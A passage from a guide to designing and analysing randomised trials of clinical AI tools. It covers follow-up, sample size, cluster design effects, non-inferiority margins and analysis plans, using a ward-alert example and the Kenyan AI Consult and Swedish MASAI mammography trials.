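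| Activity | Before launch | On admission | Index time | Next 30 minutes | Rest of stay | Day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Enrolment** | | | | | | |
| Test the software in silent mode | X | | | | | |
| Randomise the wards | X | | | | | |
| Start hourly scoring | | X | | | | |
| Check eligibility and enrol | | | X | | | |
| **Interventions** | | | | | | |
| Alert wards: page the nurse | | | X | | X | |
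| Alert wards: nurse's visit | | | | X | X | |
| Control wards: usual care, score hidden | | | X | X | X | |
| **Assessments** | | | | | | |
| Age, diagnoses and latest vital signs | | | X | | | |
| Time of first assessment by a doctor or rapid-response nurse | | | | X | X | |
| Transfers, intensive care and cardiac arrests | | | | X | X | |
| Death, with the date | | | | X | X | X |
| Phone call to a random sample of survivors | | | | | | X |

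The investigators randomise wards before any patient arrives, so randomisation comes before enrolment, unlike in most trials. Baseline measurements should use only values recorded before the index time, because the nurse's visit can affect later ones. The protocol also needs a time window for any activity whose timing can vary. For example, the phone call might take place between days 30 and 37, but the questions should cover only the first 30 days.

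The schedule should show the end of the intervention and the end of follow-up separately. PRECISE's diagram combines them. One of its notes says the study ends when a patient leaves intensive care, but the primary outcome also includes later deaths on the wards during the same hospital stay.

### Choosing the follow-up times

The AI Consult team telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Many of these patients had infections, so the effects of a wrong treatment might already show by day 3, when patients could still remember the visit clearly. By day 14, slower problems had had time to appear, and the period for the primary endpoint ended. If nobody answered, the assistants called every day, in some cases for weeks after day 14. The later the call, the more important it is to ask for the date of each event, because a hospital visit on day 20 doesn't count as a failure within 14 days.

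Follow-up should be long enough for the workflow to affect outcomes, but not so long that unrelated events hide its effect. Suppose the ward alerts prevent 12 deaths per 1,000 patients in the first month and have no further effect. If 80 of every 1,000 control patients die by day 30 and 250 die within a year, the alerts cut deaths by 15% at 30 days but by only 5% at one year. Ending follow-up after two days would be too early, because a patient whom the nurse kept alive only until day 4 would count as a success. Deaths at 90 days are a useful secondary outcome because they show whether the patients saved in the first month were still alive later.

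A measurement may also cover a period that began before the index time. In the opioid trial, patients earn a point at four months if they have had a naloxone order or fill in the previous year. Eight months of that year precede enrolment, so an old prescription can earn the point in any group. Gellad and colleagues plan to adjust for patients' starting scores, which helps, but counting only new orders would show the effect of the nudges more directly.

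### Using records or contacting patients

PRECISE collects all its data from the health record. The team extracts the data every month during the trial and one last time a month after it ends. This method costs little, treats both groups alike and leaves almost no outcomes missing. A change of record system can disrupt the plan, as it did in the opioid trial, so investigators should ask the hospital about any such change before they set the dates.

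The trial hospitals' records don't include care that patients receive elsewhere. Suppose 100 control patients and 80 alert patients need emergency care after going home, and a fifth of each group go to a hospital outside the trial. The records will show 80 control patients and 64 alert patients. The relative reduction is still 20%, but the difference has shrunk from 20 patients to 16. The bias is worse if the workflow changes where patients go. If the nurse's visit makes patients more likely to return to the same hospital, the records will include a larger share of the alert group's emergency care, and that group will seem to need more care relative to the control group than it really does.

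Phone calls can reveal care at other hospitals and symptoms that never led to a visit. But they cost more, and some patients can't be reached, as with 90 people in Kenya. The call can also affect the outcome, because a mother who is asked on day 3 whether her child is better may decide to go back to the clinic. Calling both groups on the same days makes this effect similar in each, but the calls can still raise the overall number of return visits.

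The method also affects how many harms a trial finds. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* distinguishes between asking every participant about specific harms and waiting for someone to report them. In the ward-alert trial, staff on alert wards might report more problems because they know the investigators are interested in the alerts. The investigators should therefore look for the main harms, such as falls and delayed calls to other patients, in the same way on every ward.

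The ward-alert trial can count deaths by combining hospital records with official death records, which also cover patients who have gone home. Calling a random sample of 200 survivors in each group would show how much other care the records miss. If the survivors report many more emergency visits than the hospital recorded, and the gap differs between the groups, the investigators shouldn't use the recorded visits to judge whether the alerts reduced emergency visits.

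## Calculating sample size and power

The number of patients the ward-alert trial needs depends mainly on the death rate on the control wards and the size of the fall in deaths the investigators want to detect. Suppose that in silent mode, 12% of *flagged* patients (those whose score reaches 70) die within 30 days, rather than the 8% used in earlier examples. The hospital decides that the alerts would be worth using if they cut this rate to 10%.

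### Comparing two percentages

If the trial randomised patients one at a time, each group would need *n* patients:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected death rates in the control and alert groups. The 1.960 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level. At that level, alerts that did nothing would still have a 5% chance of producing a "significant" difference in one direction or the other. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The square brackets hold the chance variation in patients' outcomes, which is greatest when half of them die. For a fall from 12% to 10%, the formula gives:

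7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.0900) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,840

The trial therefore needs about 3,840 flagged patients per group. The result would be significant if the observed difference were at least 1.4 percentage points. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and increases the sample size to about 5,140 per group.

The assumed difference between the groups affects the sample size most, because the formula squares it. To detect a fall from 12% to 11%, each group would need about 16,000 patients. Investigators can easily convince themselves to expect a large effect, because it makes the trial affordable. They should instead use the smallest improvement that would change the hospital's decision, provided the workflow could plausibly achieve it.

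A trial also needs more patients when the death rate is lower. If 8% of control patients died and the alerts prevented the same one death in six, each group would need about 6,000 patients.

### Allowing for wards

The ward-alert trial randomises wards, and patients on the same ward share nurses, doctors and habits of care, so their outcomes tend to be similar. The *intracluster correlation* measures this similarity as the share of the outcome's total variation that lies between clusters, which here are wards. With an average death rate of 12%, even a correlation of 0.01 means that wards' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. About a third of wards would have a rate below 9% or above 15%.

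As Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) explain in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, the simplest approach is to calculate the number for individual patients and multiply it by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intracluster correlation

With *m* = 100 flagged patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99. The required number of patients almost doubles, from 3,840 to about 7,640 per group, so the trial needs 77 wards per group, or 154 in total.

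No single hospital has that many wards. If each hospital had 20 general wards, the trial would need eight hospitals. A trial in one such hospital, with 10 wards and 1,000 flagged patients in each group, would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the fall from 12% to 10%.

### More wards or more patients per ward

Running the trial for longer would bring in more patients without recruiting more wards, but it helps less than one might expect:

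| Flagged patients per ward | Design effect | Wards per group | Patients per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1.24 | 191 | 4,775 |
| 50 | 1.49 | 115 | 5,750 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 77 | 7,700 |
| 200 | 2.99 | 58 | 11,600 |
| 400 | 4.99 | 48 | 19,200 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 43 | 43,000 |

A ward's recorded death rate differs from the average partly by chance and partly because the ward really is different. With 100 patients per ward, these two sources of variation are about equal. Increasing that to 1,000 reduces the chance variation to about one percentage point but leaves the real differences between wards unchanged, so averaging those out requires more wards.

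*How to design efficient cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Eldridge and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate the minimum number of clusters per group, however large the clusters are. It is the number of patients needed per group under individual randomisation, multiplied by the intracluster correlation. For the ward-alert trial this is 3,840 × 0.01 = 38.4, so each group needs at least 39 wards. With exactly 39, each ward would have to supply more than 6,000 flagged patients.

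The main example is a trial of a rapid test for Group B streptococcus, a bacterium that women can pass to their babies during birth. The investigators hoped the test would cut the proportion of women prescribed antibiotics in labour from 60% to 45%. They wanted few hospitals because each needed a costly rented machine. For 90% power, they would have needed 1,383 women per hospital (19,362 in total) with seven hospitals per group, but only 103 per hospital (1,854 in total) with nine. They chose 10 hospitals per group, with about 85 women per hospital.

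Insisting on a round figure for power can also be wasteful. With seven hospitals per group, 80% power would have required only 1,246 women, while 90% would have required another 18,000. Including extra patients is less wasteful if the hospital already records the outcome for everyone, as it does with deaths, and they can still narrow the confidence interval slightly or help with secondary questions.

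### Wards of different sizes

Wards don't all have 100 flagged patients. An extra patient on a large ward adds less information than a small ward loses by having one fewer, so unequal sizes reduce power. The adjusted formula uses the average ward size, m̄, and the coefficient of variation, CV, which is the standard deviation of ward size divided by the average:

design effect = 1 + [(CV² + 1) × m̄ − 1] × intracluster correlation

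Rutterford and colleagues recommend allowing for unequal cluster sizes when the coefficient of variation in cluster size exceeds 0.23. Trials often exceed this threshold. *Cluster randomized trials utilizing primary care electronic health records* reports coefficients of 0.53 and 0.56 for two trials in British general practices. In the stroke trial, which had the higher coefficient, each practice contributed between 19 and 343 patients.

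If wards varied in size as much as those practices, the design effect would be 2.30 and the ward-alert trial would need 89 wards per group instead of 77. The formula slightly overestimates the number needed, because most analyses of individual patients use the data more efficiently than it assumes. According to *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss*, unequal cluster sizes reduce power only slightly in stepped-wedge trials with a continuous outcome, such as blood pressure.

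### When nobody knows the correlation

The intracluster correlation is often the least certain number in the calculation. If it turned out to be 0.02, the trial with 77 wards per group would have 63% power instead of 80%, and would need 115 wards per group to reach 80%.

The team can reduce the uncertainty by using hospital records to calculate the correlation among patients flagged in silent mode, with the same score, threshold and outcome as the trial. A published figure may not be comparable, because adjusting for patients' characteristics or earlier results can change the correlation. Investigators can also re-estimate it during the trial and enrol more wards if necessary. Rutterford and colleagues note that few cluster trials have done this, and that nobody knows how early in a trial the estimate becomes reliable.

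Silent-mode data can reduce the number of wards needed as well. Adjusting for each ward's death rate before the trial removes part of the lasting difference between wards. If silent mode also covers 100 flagged patients per ward, and wards' underlying death rates in the two periods have a correlation of 0.8, the number of wards needed falls from 77 to about 65 per group.

A trial with few clusters needs a further correction, usually one extra cluster in each group, because the formula assumes that there are many. This makes little difference to a trial with 77 wards, but a trial with five wards per group would grow by a fifth. Adding one or two more can allow for a whole ward closing or dropping out.

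### When staff ignore some alerts

So far, we have assumed that offering the alerts lowers deaths by two percentage points. Suppose instead that a patient benefits only if the nurse acts on the alert, and that acting on it lowers the risk of death by two points. In the earlier table of alerts and nurses' responses, nurses examined 600 of 1,000 flagged patients in time. The difference between the groups is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, with deaths falling from 12% to 10.8%. This reduction in the average effect is called *dilution*.

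| Alerts acted on | Difference in deaths | Patients per group, before clustering | Wards per group, with clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.0 points | 3,840 | 77 |
| 80% | 1.6 points | 6,100 | 122 |
| 60% | 1.2 points | 11,000 | 220 |
| 40% | 0.8 points | 25,100 | 501 |

If staff act on 60% of alerts, the trial needs nearly three times as many patients as it would if they acted on every alert. If that rose to 80%, the trial would need almost 100 fewer wards per group. Spending three months on better phones and more nurses before the trial could therefore cost far less than enrolling the extra wards.

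The first column should show the *extra* share of patients who get prompt care because of the alerts. In the earlier example of the complier effect, that share was 40%, so the last row would apply.

Investigators can also mistakenly allow for dilution twice. If they take the expected fall from an earlier trial that compared everyone offered alerts with everyone who wasn't, ignored alerts have already reduced that estimate. Rutterford and colleagues make a similar point about pragmatic trials, which usually measure an intervention's effect under ordinary levels of non-compliance.

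### Flagged patients or everyone on the ward

Counting deaths among everyone admitted would avoid the work of calculating hidden scores on the control wards. But suppose the model flags 10% of patients, and 1% of the others die whether or not the ward has alerts. The overall death rates are:

control wards: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.1%

alert wards: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

If the analysis includes all patients instead of only the 10% who are flagged, the alerts prevent the same number of deaths, but the difference in mortality between groups shrinks to 0.2 percentage points. The formula then gives about 77,000 patients per group, before adjusting for clustering. Finding 3,840 flagged patients per group takes 38,400 admissions, about half as many. Including the other 90% of patients adds deaths that the alerts can't prevent, and chance variation in those deaths makes the benefit harder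 to detect.

Analysing only flagged patients misses any harm to the rest, who may wait longer while the nurse answers pages. The investigators should therefore report deaths among all admissions as a secondary outcome, even though the trial has too few patients to measure a small change in mortality precisely.

### Recalculating the AI Consult trial

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They assumed a design effect of 1.5, 80% power and the loss of 10% of patients, and set a target of 9,000 patients, or about 90 for each of 100 clinical officers. The calculation can be retraced in four steps:

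1. The formula for two percentages gives about 2,315 patients per group, or 4,630 in total.
2. Multiplying by the design effect of 1.5 gives about 6,950.
3. Dividing by 0.9, to allow for lost patients, gives about 7,700.
4. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer implies an intracluster correlation of 0.5 ÷ 89, or about 0.006.

The target of 9,000 was therefore larger than required. Unequal numbers of patients per officer could have raised the requirement, to about 8,400 with a coefficient of variation of 0.5.

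The trial analysed 9,347 patients, and under the same assumptions it had about a 90% chance of detecting a halving of treatment failure. But if officers had acted on the advice for only half of the patients who were going to have a treatment failure, the tool would have had to prevent failure in all of that half to halve the overall rate.

The observed odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.55%. Detecting that fall with 80% power would take roughly 40,000 patients, or 44,000 with 10% lost to follow-up. The trial had only about a 27% chance of detecting it. A second trial shouldn't simply adopt 0.77 as its target, because the estimate is very uncertain. The earlier calculation from diagnostic errors suggested a reduction of 1.3 failures per 1,000 patients. If that were the true effect, a trial would need more than half a million patients.

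Agweyu and colleagues considered enlarging the trial to measure serious adverse events (hospital admissions and deaths). After the first meeting of the trial's data and safety monitoring board, PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, hired two independent academics to work out how many patients this would take. Their simulations produced the figure of more than 100,000 mentioned earlier, and the trial's stakeholders decided not to extend it.

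The simple formula gives a similar result. Serious events occurred in 0.37% of control patients, and detecting an odds ratio of 0.77 from that rate would take about 144,000 patients, even without clustering. Enrolling that many at the trial's rate of roughly 9,700 patients in 12 weeks would have taken more than three years, and GPT-4o would have been long out of date by then.

### Showing that a tool is not much worse

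Some AI tools are meant to save work while keeping patients as safe as before. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than a stated amount, the *margin*. Investigators fix the margin in advance, and the new method is non-inferior if the unfavourable end of the confidence interval for the difference is better than the margin. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a very small trial would miss most real differences.

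The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening didn't need the large increase in sample size that comes with randomising clinics, because it randomised individual women and the same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for the risk of cancer, and only those that scored 10 out of 10 had two readers. The rest had one. Radiologists in this group also saw the score and, for riskier mammograms, marks on suspicious areas.

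The primary endpoint was *interval cancer*, a breast cancer that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues weighed interval cancers against reading workload and chose a margin of 20%. The AI method would pass if the trial could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the control rate.

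*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result for 105,934 randomised women. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior to the control.

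Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. The margin, 20% of 1.76 per 1,000, is about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women, and screening that many women with AI saves about 2,600 readings. The investigators were in effect prepared to accept up to one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved. Stating the margin this way lets patients and doctors judge whether they would accept the same exchange.

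The trial of AI-supported mammography screening doesn't establish that the AI method reduced breast cancer diagnoses in the following years, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that it reduced them by 12%. The confidence interval includes both a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. If the methods were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

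The planned sample size was also optimistic. Lång and colleagues expected 100,000 women to give at least 80% power. If the two methods had exactly the same rate of interval cancers, the number of cancers needed in each group would be about:

2 × 7.85 ÷ (ln 1.2)² ≈ 470

The trial had about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. With so few cases, a method exactly as good as standard reading would have had only about a one in four chance of being shown non-inferior. The plan reaches 80% power only if the AI method cuts interval cancers by about a quarter. The trial did show non-inferiority, and that result is valid evidence despite the small numbers. The AI group's higher rate of cancers found at screening (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0) also makes it less likely that the method misses more cancers.

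Waiting two years for interval cancers could have exposed many women to a bad method, so the team also set a limit for an earlier check. They could have stopped the trial if single reading had cut the detection rate from the usual 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 3. They calculated that ruling this out with more than 80% power would take 80,000 women. At that point the AI group's rate was 6.1 per 1,000, and the trial continued.

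A trial can also pass because its margin is too generous. EMJ's *AI Program Matches Human Coaching in Diabetes Prevention* describes an American trial that compared an AI-led programme with human coaching in 368 adults at risk of diabetes. After a year, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had reached the target for weight, exercise or blood sugar. The margin was 15 percentage points, so an AI programme with a success rate of 17%, little more than half that of human coaching, would have been within it. The confidence interval ruled out a shortfall of more than 8.2 points, which is better than the margin required but still about a quarter of the human coaches' success rate.

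A strict margin is expensive. Suppose a hospital that already uses ward alerts wants to switch to a model that sends half as many pages, provided that deaths rise by no more than one percentage point. If 12% of flagged patients die with either model, each group needs about 16,600 patients before clustering:

7.85 × 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 16,600

Contamination and ignored alerts are more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial than in a trial meant to show a benefit. Both problems make the groups more alike, which makes a benefit harder to show but non-inferiority easier to show. A worse tool can therefore be judged non-inferior because hardly anyone used it.

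Agweyu and colleagues concluded that the tool in the AI Consult trial was safe, but the confidence interval for hospital admissions and deaths extends to an odds ratio of 1.94. They acknowledge that the trial wasn't large enough to rule out rare harms and had no non-inferiority or safety framework set in advance.

### How precisely a trial measures delivery

A trial usually needs far fewer patients to measure implementation endpoints than to measure deaths. In the earlier example, staff assessed 75% of flagged patients within 30 minutes on the alert wards and 45% on the control wards. Before adjusting for clustering, 38 patients per group would be enough to detect that difference. A trial large enough to measure deaths can therefore measure delivery well and compare it between hospitals or between day and night shifts.

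Power doesn't apply to endpoints that exist only in the intervention group, such as answered pages. For these, investigators should ask how wide the confidence interval will be. For a proportion *p* measured in *n* cases, the 95% interval extends in each direction by about:

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

In the AI Consult trial, officers fully followed 195 (19.5%) of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed. The formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 17.0% to 22.0%, but this is valid only if the alerts are independent. The alerts came from at most 52 officers, and some officers probably followed advice much more readily than others. If each officer had about 19 alerts and the intracluster correlation were 0.1, the design effect would be 2.8 and the interval would widen to about 15% to 24%.

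Behaviour can easily vary more between clinicians than death rates do between wards, so this correction for clustering matters even in a large trial. Suppose eight rapid-response nurses each receive 100 pages and together answer 60% in time. Treating the 800 pages as independent gives a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. If responses from the same nurse have a correlation of 0.1, the margin is about 11 points. A longer trial with the same eight nurses would barely narrow this margin, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having only eight nurses.

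### Simulating the trial

Formulas exist for many designs beyond two groups of wards. In a *cluster crossover*, for example, each ward has alerts for one period and usual care for another, so it acts partly as its own control. Suppose each ward supplies 50 flagged patients per period, with an intracluster correlation of 0.01 within a period and 0.008 between periods. Rutterford and colleagues' formula gives a design effect of 1.09, so the trial needs about 84 wards in total instead of 154. This design could work for an alert that changes a single order, but would be risky for one that teaches nurses lasting habits, because those habits could carry over into a later period of usual care.

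When several complications occur together, simulation is often easier than finding a formula. The investigators write a short program that invents a trial and analyses it, then repeats the process thousands of times:

1. Create the wards, with realistic sizes and underlying death rates that vary by the assumed amount.
2. Assign the wards to groups as the real trial would.
3. Create the flagged patients, and decide at random which of them get a timely visit.
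4. Lower the risk of death for patients whom the visit helps, and decide at random who dies.
5. Run the planned analysis and record whether the result is significant.

The share of simulated trials with a significant result is an estimate of the power. With 1,000 simulations, an estimate of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The program can include whatever the team expects, such as winter deaths, hospitals that start late, patients who change wards or nurses who respond less often after six months.

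The team should also run the program with alerts that have no effect. About 5% of those simulated trials should give a significant result. If 9% do, the analysis produces too many false positives, which is common when there are few clusters, and the team needs to change the method before trusting any estimate of power.

A simulation still depends on its assumptions, so a single power estimate is of little use. For the ward-alert trial, the investigators could simulate every combination of three intracluster correlations (0.005, 0.01 and 0.02) and three rates of response to the alerts (40%, 60% and 80%), and publish all nine results with the code. If only the most favourable combinations reach 80% power, they need more hospitals, or a higher response rate before the trial starts.

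## Planning the analysis and the monitoring

To simulate the trial, the investigators have to decide how they will analyse it. They should write those decisions into a *statistical analysis plan*, which fixes the analyses before anyone sees the outcomes by group.

Gamble, Krishan and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines for the Content of Statistical Analysis Plans in Clinical Trials*, list 55 items that a plan should cover. They recommend writing it before the trial collects any data. The last chance to change it comes after the trial ends, while the people checking the data still don't know which group each patient was in. For the ward-alert trial, the main decisions could be:

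| Decision | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Who counts | Every patient whose score reached 70, in the group of the ward where that happened |
| Clustering | A model that allows patients on the same ward to have similar outcomes |
| Covariates (characteristics to adjust for) | Hospital, type of ward, the ward's death rate in silent mode and the patient's age |
| Missing outcomes | Analyse patients with known outcomes, then test other assumptions about the rest |
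| Subgroups | Medical and surgical wards, day and night |
| Multiple comparisons | One primary test at the 5% level, with all other results treated as exploratory |
| Adherence | A nurse's visit within 30 minutes of the page |
| Later ideas | Label any analysis added after seeing the results "post hoc" |

### How adjustment reversed the AI Consult result

In the AI Consult trial, treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 controls (2.0%). Without adjustment, the odds ratio is 1.08, slightly against the tool. Agweyu and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which in outline is:

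log odds of failure = baseline + AI effect + officer effect + clinic effect

The officer and clinic effects account for some officers and clinics having more failures than others, whichever group they are in. Converting the AI effect back from a logarithm gives the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77.

Adjusting for clinic can reverse a trial's result. Suppose an AI tool prevents a quarter of failures in each of two clinics, but the AI group has more of its patients in the clinic where failure is common. The AI group could then have a higher overall failure rate than the control group.

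| | Control patients | Control failures | AI patients | AI failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 2,000 | 75 (3.75%) |
| Clinic B | 3,000 | 30 (1%) | 2,000 | 15 (0.75%) |
| Both | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) | 4,000 | 90 (2.25%) |

The combined figures make the tool look harmful. An analyst can correct this by weighting each clinic's rates by its share of all patients, so that both groups have the same mix of clinics. Clinic A has 3,000 of the 8,000 patients, so its rates get a weight of 0.375 and Clinic B's get 0.625. The failure rate is then 2.5% without the tool and about 1.9% with it, which is the true reduction of a quarter.

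The Kenyan clinics were unbalanced in the same way. Zimmerman, the clinic mentioned earlier, had 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the controls. Kawangware had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585.

For differences between clinics to explain the change in the odds ratio from 1.08 to 0.77, the AI group's patients would, without the tool, have failed about 1.4 times as often as the controls (1.08 ÷ 0.77), or 2.8% against 2.0%. If Zimmerman alone caused this, about 7% of its control patients would have to fail, against 1.5% elsewhere. If all eight clinics with more AI patients than controls contributed equally, about 3.5% of their control patients would have to fail, against 1.3% in the other eight.

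The second pattern is plausible, but the article gives only odds ratios by clinic, not failure rates. The odds ratios favour the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. With only about 12 failures per clinic, most of the estimates would favour the same side as the overall result.

Differences between officers could also have contributed. If one officer in the AI group saw 300 patients and had 20 failures among them, the AI group's failure rate without that officer would be 1.9%, below the controls' rate. The model treats that officer as one unusual officer out of 52, while the crude percentage gives full weight to all 300 patients. A table of failures by clinic and by anonymised officer would show which explanation is right.

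The adjusted result is still the better estimate, because the investigators used the same kind of model for their other yes-or-no outcomes and did not choose it to make this result look better. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted result shows a clear effect.

### Choosing what to adjust for

Adjusting for characteristics that predict the outcome makes the estimate more precise. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the CONSORT checklist for reporting trials, also advises adjusting for any factor used to stratify the randomisation. It warns against testing for differences between the groups at the start and adjusting for any that are significant, because if the randomisation worked, all such differences are due to chance.

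Investigators should adjust only for variables the intervention can't change. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the patient's diagnosis, among other characteristics, in a further analysis that gave an odds ratio of 0.72. But officers in the AI group recorded the diagnosis with the tool's help. If the tool led them to recognise mild pneumonia that others would have called a cold, the pneumonia patients in the AI group would be less sick on average than those in the control group. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis would then make the tool look more effective than it was.

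The article also gives two different lists of covariates for this analysis. The text mentions sex, age, time of day and day of the week, while a note to the results table adds diagnosis and the officer's experience. A plan that names every covariate prevents this kind of confusion.

### Missing outcomes, subgroups and multiple comparisons

The Kenyan analysis left out the 90 patients lost to follow-up (61 in the AI group and 29 in the control group). That is nearly half the number of recorded failures (196).

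A sensitivity analysis shows how much the lost patients could matter. If treatment failed in 10% of the lost patients in both groups, the rates would be 2.3% in the AI group and 2.1% in the control group, almost the same as before. If treatment failed in every lost AI patient and no lost control patient, the rates would be 3.4% and 2.0%. In the reverse case, they would be 2.1% and 2.6%. Neither extreme is believable, but even a few missing patients can matter when the outcome is rare.

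The plan should compare effects between subgroups directly, using a test of interaction. A significant result in children and a non-significant one in adults doesn't show that the tool works better in children, because the trial may have had too few failures among adults to detect an effect. Agweyu and colleagues used interaction tests and found no sign that the effect varied by age, type of condition or time of visit. But only 356 patients came at night. At the average failure rate, about seven of them would have had a failure, so the trial could hardly have detected a difference between night and day.

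The more comparisons a trial makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. The Kenyan trial made nine comparisons of prescribing and of care for high blood pressure, diabetes and malnutrition, without correcting for their number. If the tool had affected none of these and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be 37%.

One comparison did have a *p*-value below 0.05. Officers with the tool classed fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%, *p* = 0.023). The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides 0.05 by nine and requires a *p*-value below 0.0056, which this result doesn't meet. The investigators suggest that the tool had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes. But the numbers diagnosed were almost identical (32 and 33), so chance seems at least as likely an explanation. The better ratings of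 officers' notes, all with *p*-values below 0.001, would still be significant after such a correction.

Agweyu and colleagues clearly labelled their post hoc analyses of spending, consultation time, and hospital admissions and deaths, but labelling an analysis doesn't correct a poor method. They compared consultation times with a test that treats every patient as independent and got a *p*-value of 0.031. Some officers work faster than others, so consultation times for the same officer's patients are likely to be correlated. If the intracluster correlation were 0.05, allowing for it would raise the *p*-value to about 0.36, so the evidence that the tool slightly lengthened consultations is weak.

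### Whether the main analysis was "intention-to-treat"

The definition of intention-to-treat analysis in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* requires including everyone who was randomised. Agweyu and colleagues call their main analysis intention-to-treat, but it left out 1,244 of the 10,591 patients who had agreed to take part.

| Reason | Patients | Could the tool have affected who was left out? |
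| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw an officer who had not joined the trial | 570 | Unlikely |
| No link to the health record | 13 | Unlikely |
| Saw officers from both groups | 306 | Yes |
| Saw several officers from the same group | 254 | Yes |
| Withdrew or could not be reached | 101 | Yes |

According to the methods section, patients managed by an officer from the wrong group stayed in the intention-to-treat analysis and were excluded only from the per-protocol analysis. But the flow diagram shows that the 306 mixed-group patients were excluded before either analysis. The results section describes the other 254 as patients whose exposure or group might have been misclassified. But according to the diagram, each of these patients saw officers from only one group, so their group was clear.

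Exclusions like these can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients and 20 failures, so the tool has no effect on failures. Patients who are still ill come back, and some see a second officer. The tool reminds officers to arrange reviews, so 10 of the 20 failing patients in the AI group see a second officer, compared with 5 in the control group. If the investigators exclude these 15 patients, the failure rates become 1.0% (10 of 990) in the AI group and 1.5% (15 of 995) in the control group, and the tool appears to prevent a third of failures.

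There is no evidence that this happened in Kenya, but the analysis excluded the 560 patients who saw several officers, a large group compared with 196 failures. If 5% of them had a treatment failure, the analysis left out 28 failures. If the odds ratio stays near 0.77 when these patients are counted under their first officer, the exclusions had little effect on the result.

The term "intention-to-treat" is often used loosely. *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* found that 22% of the trials described this way in four leading journals in 2008 excluded patients for not following the protocol. An earlier review had found 13% in 1999, though the increase could be due to chance. Stating exactly which patients an analysis includes is safer than relying on the label.

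### Catching access errors with logs

Because of a configuration error, the officers treating 45 control patients had access to AI Consult. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts these patients as controls, since a hospital's own software would also have faults. The per-protocol analysis excludes 33 controls who are in the main analysis, probably those of the 45 who had not already dropped out for other reasons. Removing 33 patients, one of whom had a treatment failure, could hardly have changed the odds ratio, so the matching results offer little reassurance.

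Agweyu and colleagues say that the team found and corrected the error promptly. A log can help detect such errors automatically. Each time the model runs, the software should record the clinician, the patient, the time, the model version and whether the output appeared on screen. A short program can compare the log with the allocation list every night and report any control clinician who received output and any AI-group clinician who saw patients but received none. The second problem is easier to miss, because a clinician may not notice that advice has stopped.

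The control group had about 56 consultations a day, so with a nightly check, even a fault affecting every control officer would have reached only about 56 patients.

### Estimating the effect of following the advice

For a tool that gives advice, investigators can also estimate the complier-average causal effect, introduced earlier for the ward alerts. They divide the effect of offering the tool by how much the offer increased the share of patients whose care matched the advice.

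Suppose the model also runs for control officers, without showing them its output. Among patients with a red alert, treatment fails in 40 per 1,000 controls and 34 per 1,000 in the AI group. Care matches the model's advice for 30% of controls and 50% of the AI group, so the tool has changed care for 20% of these patients. Dividing the difference of 6 failures per 1,000 by 0.2 gives the effect among that 20%, which is 30 fewer failures per 1,000.

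This estimate needs several assumptions besides randomisation:

- The tool affects patients only by making their care match the advice. This fails if an officer learns from one alert and treats the next patient better without one.
- No officer rejects a treatment they would otherwise have chosen because the tool recommended it.
- One officer's use of the tool doesn't affect another officer's patients.

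The definition of "following" also matters, because officers in the Kenyan trial followed most red-alert advice only in part. If the invented trial counted only full adherence, the shares might be 10% and 20%, and the same six prevented failures would become 60 per 1,000. That figure would be too high if partial adherence also helped. Dividing by 0.2 also widens the uncertainty, so a range of 16 fewer failures to 4 more for the effect of offering the tool becomes 80 fewer to 20 more.

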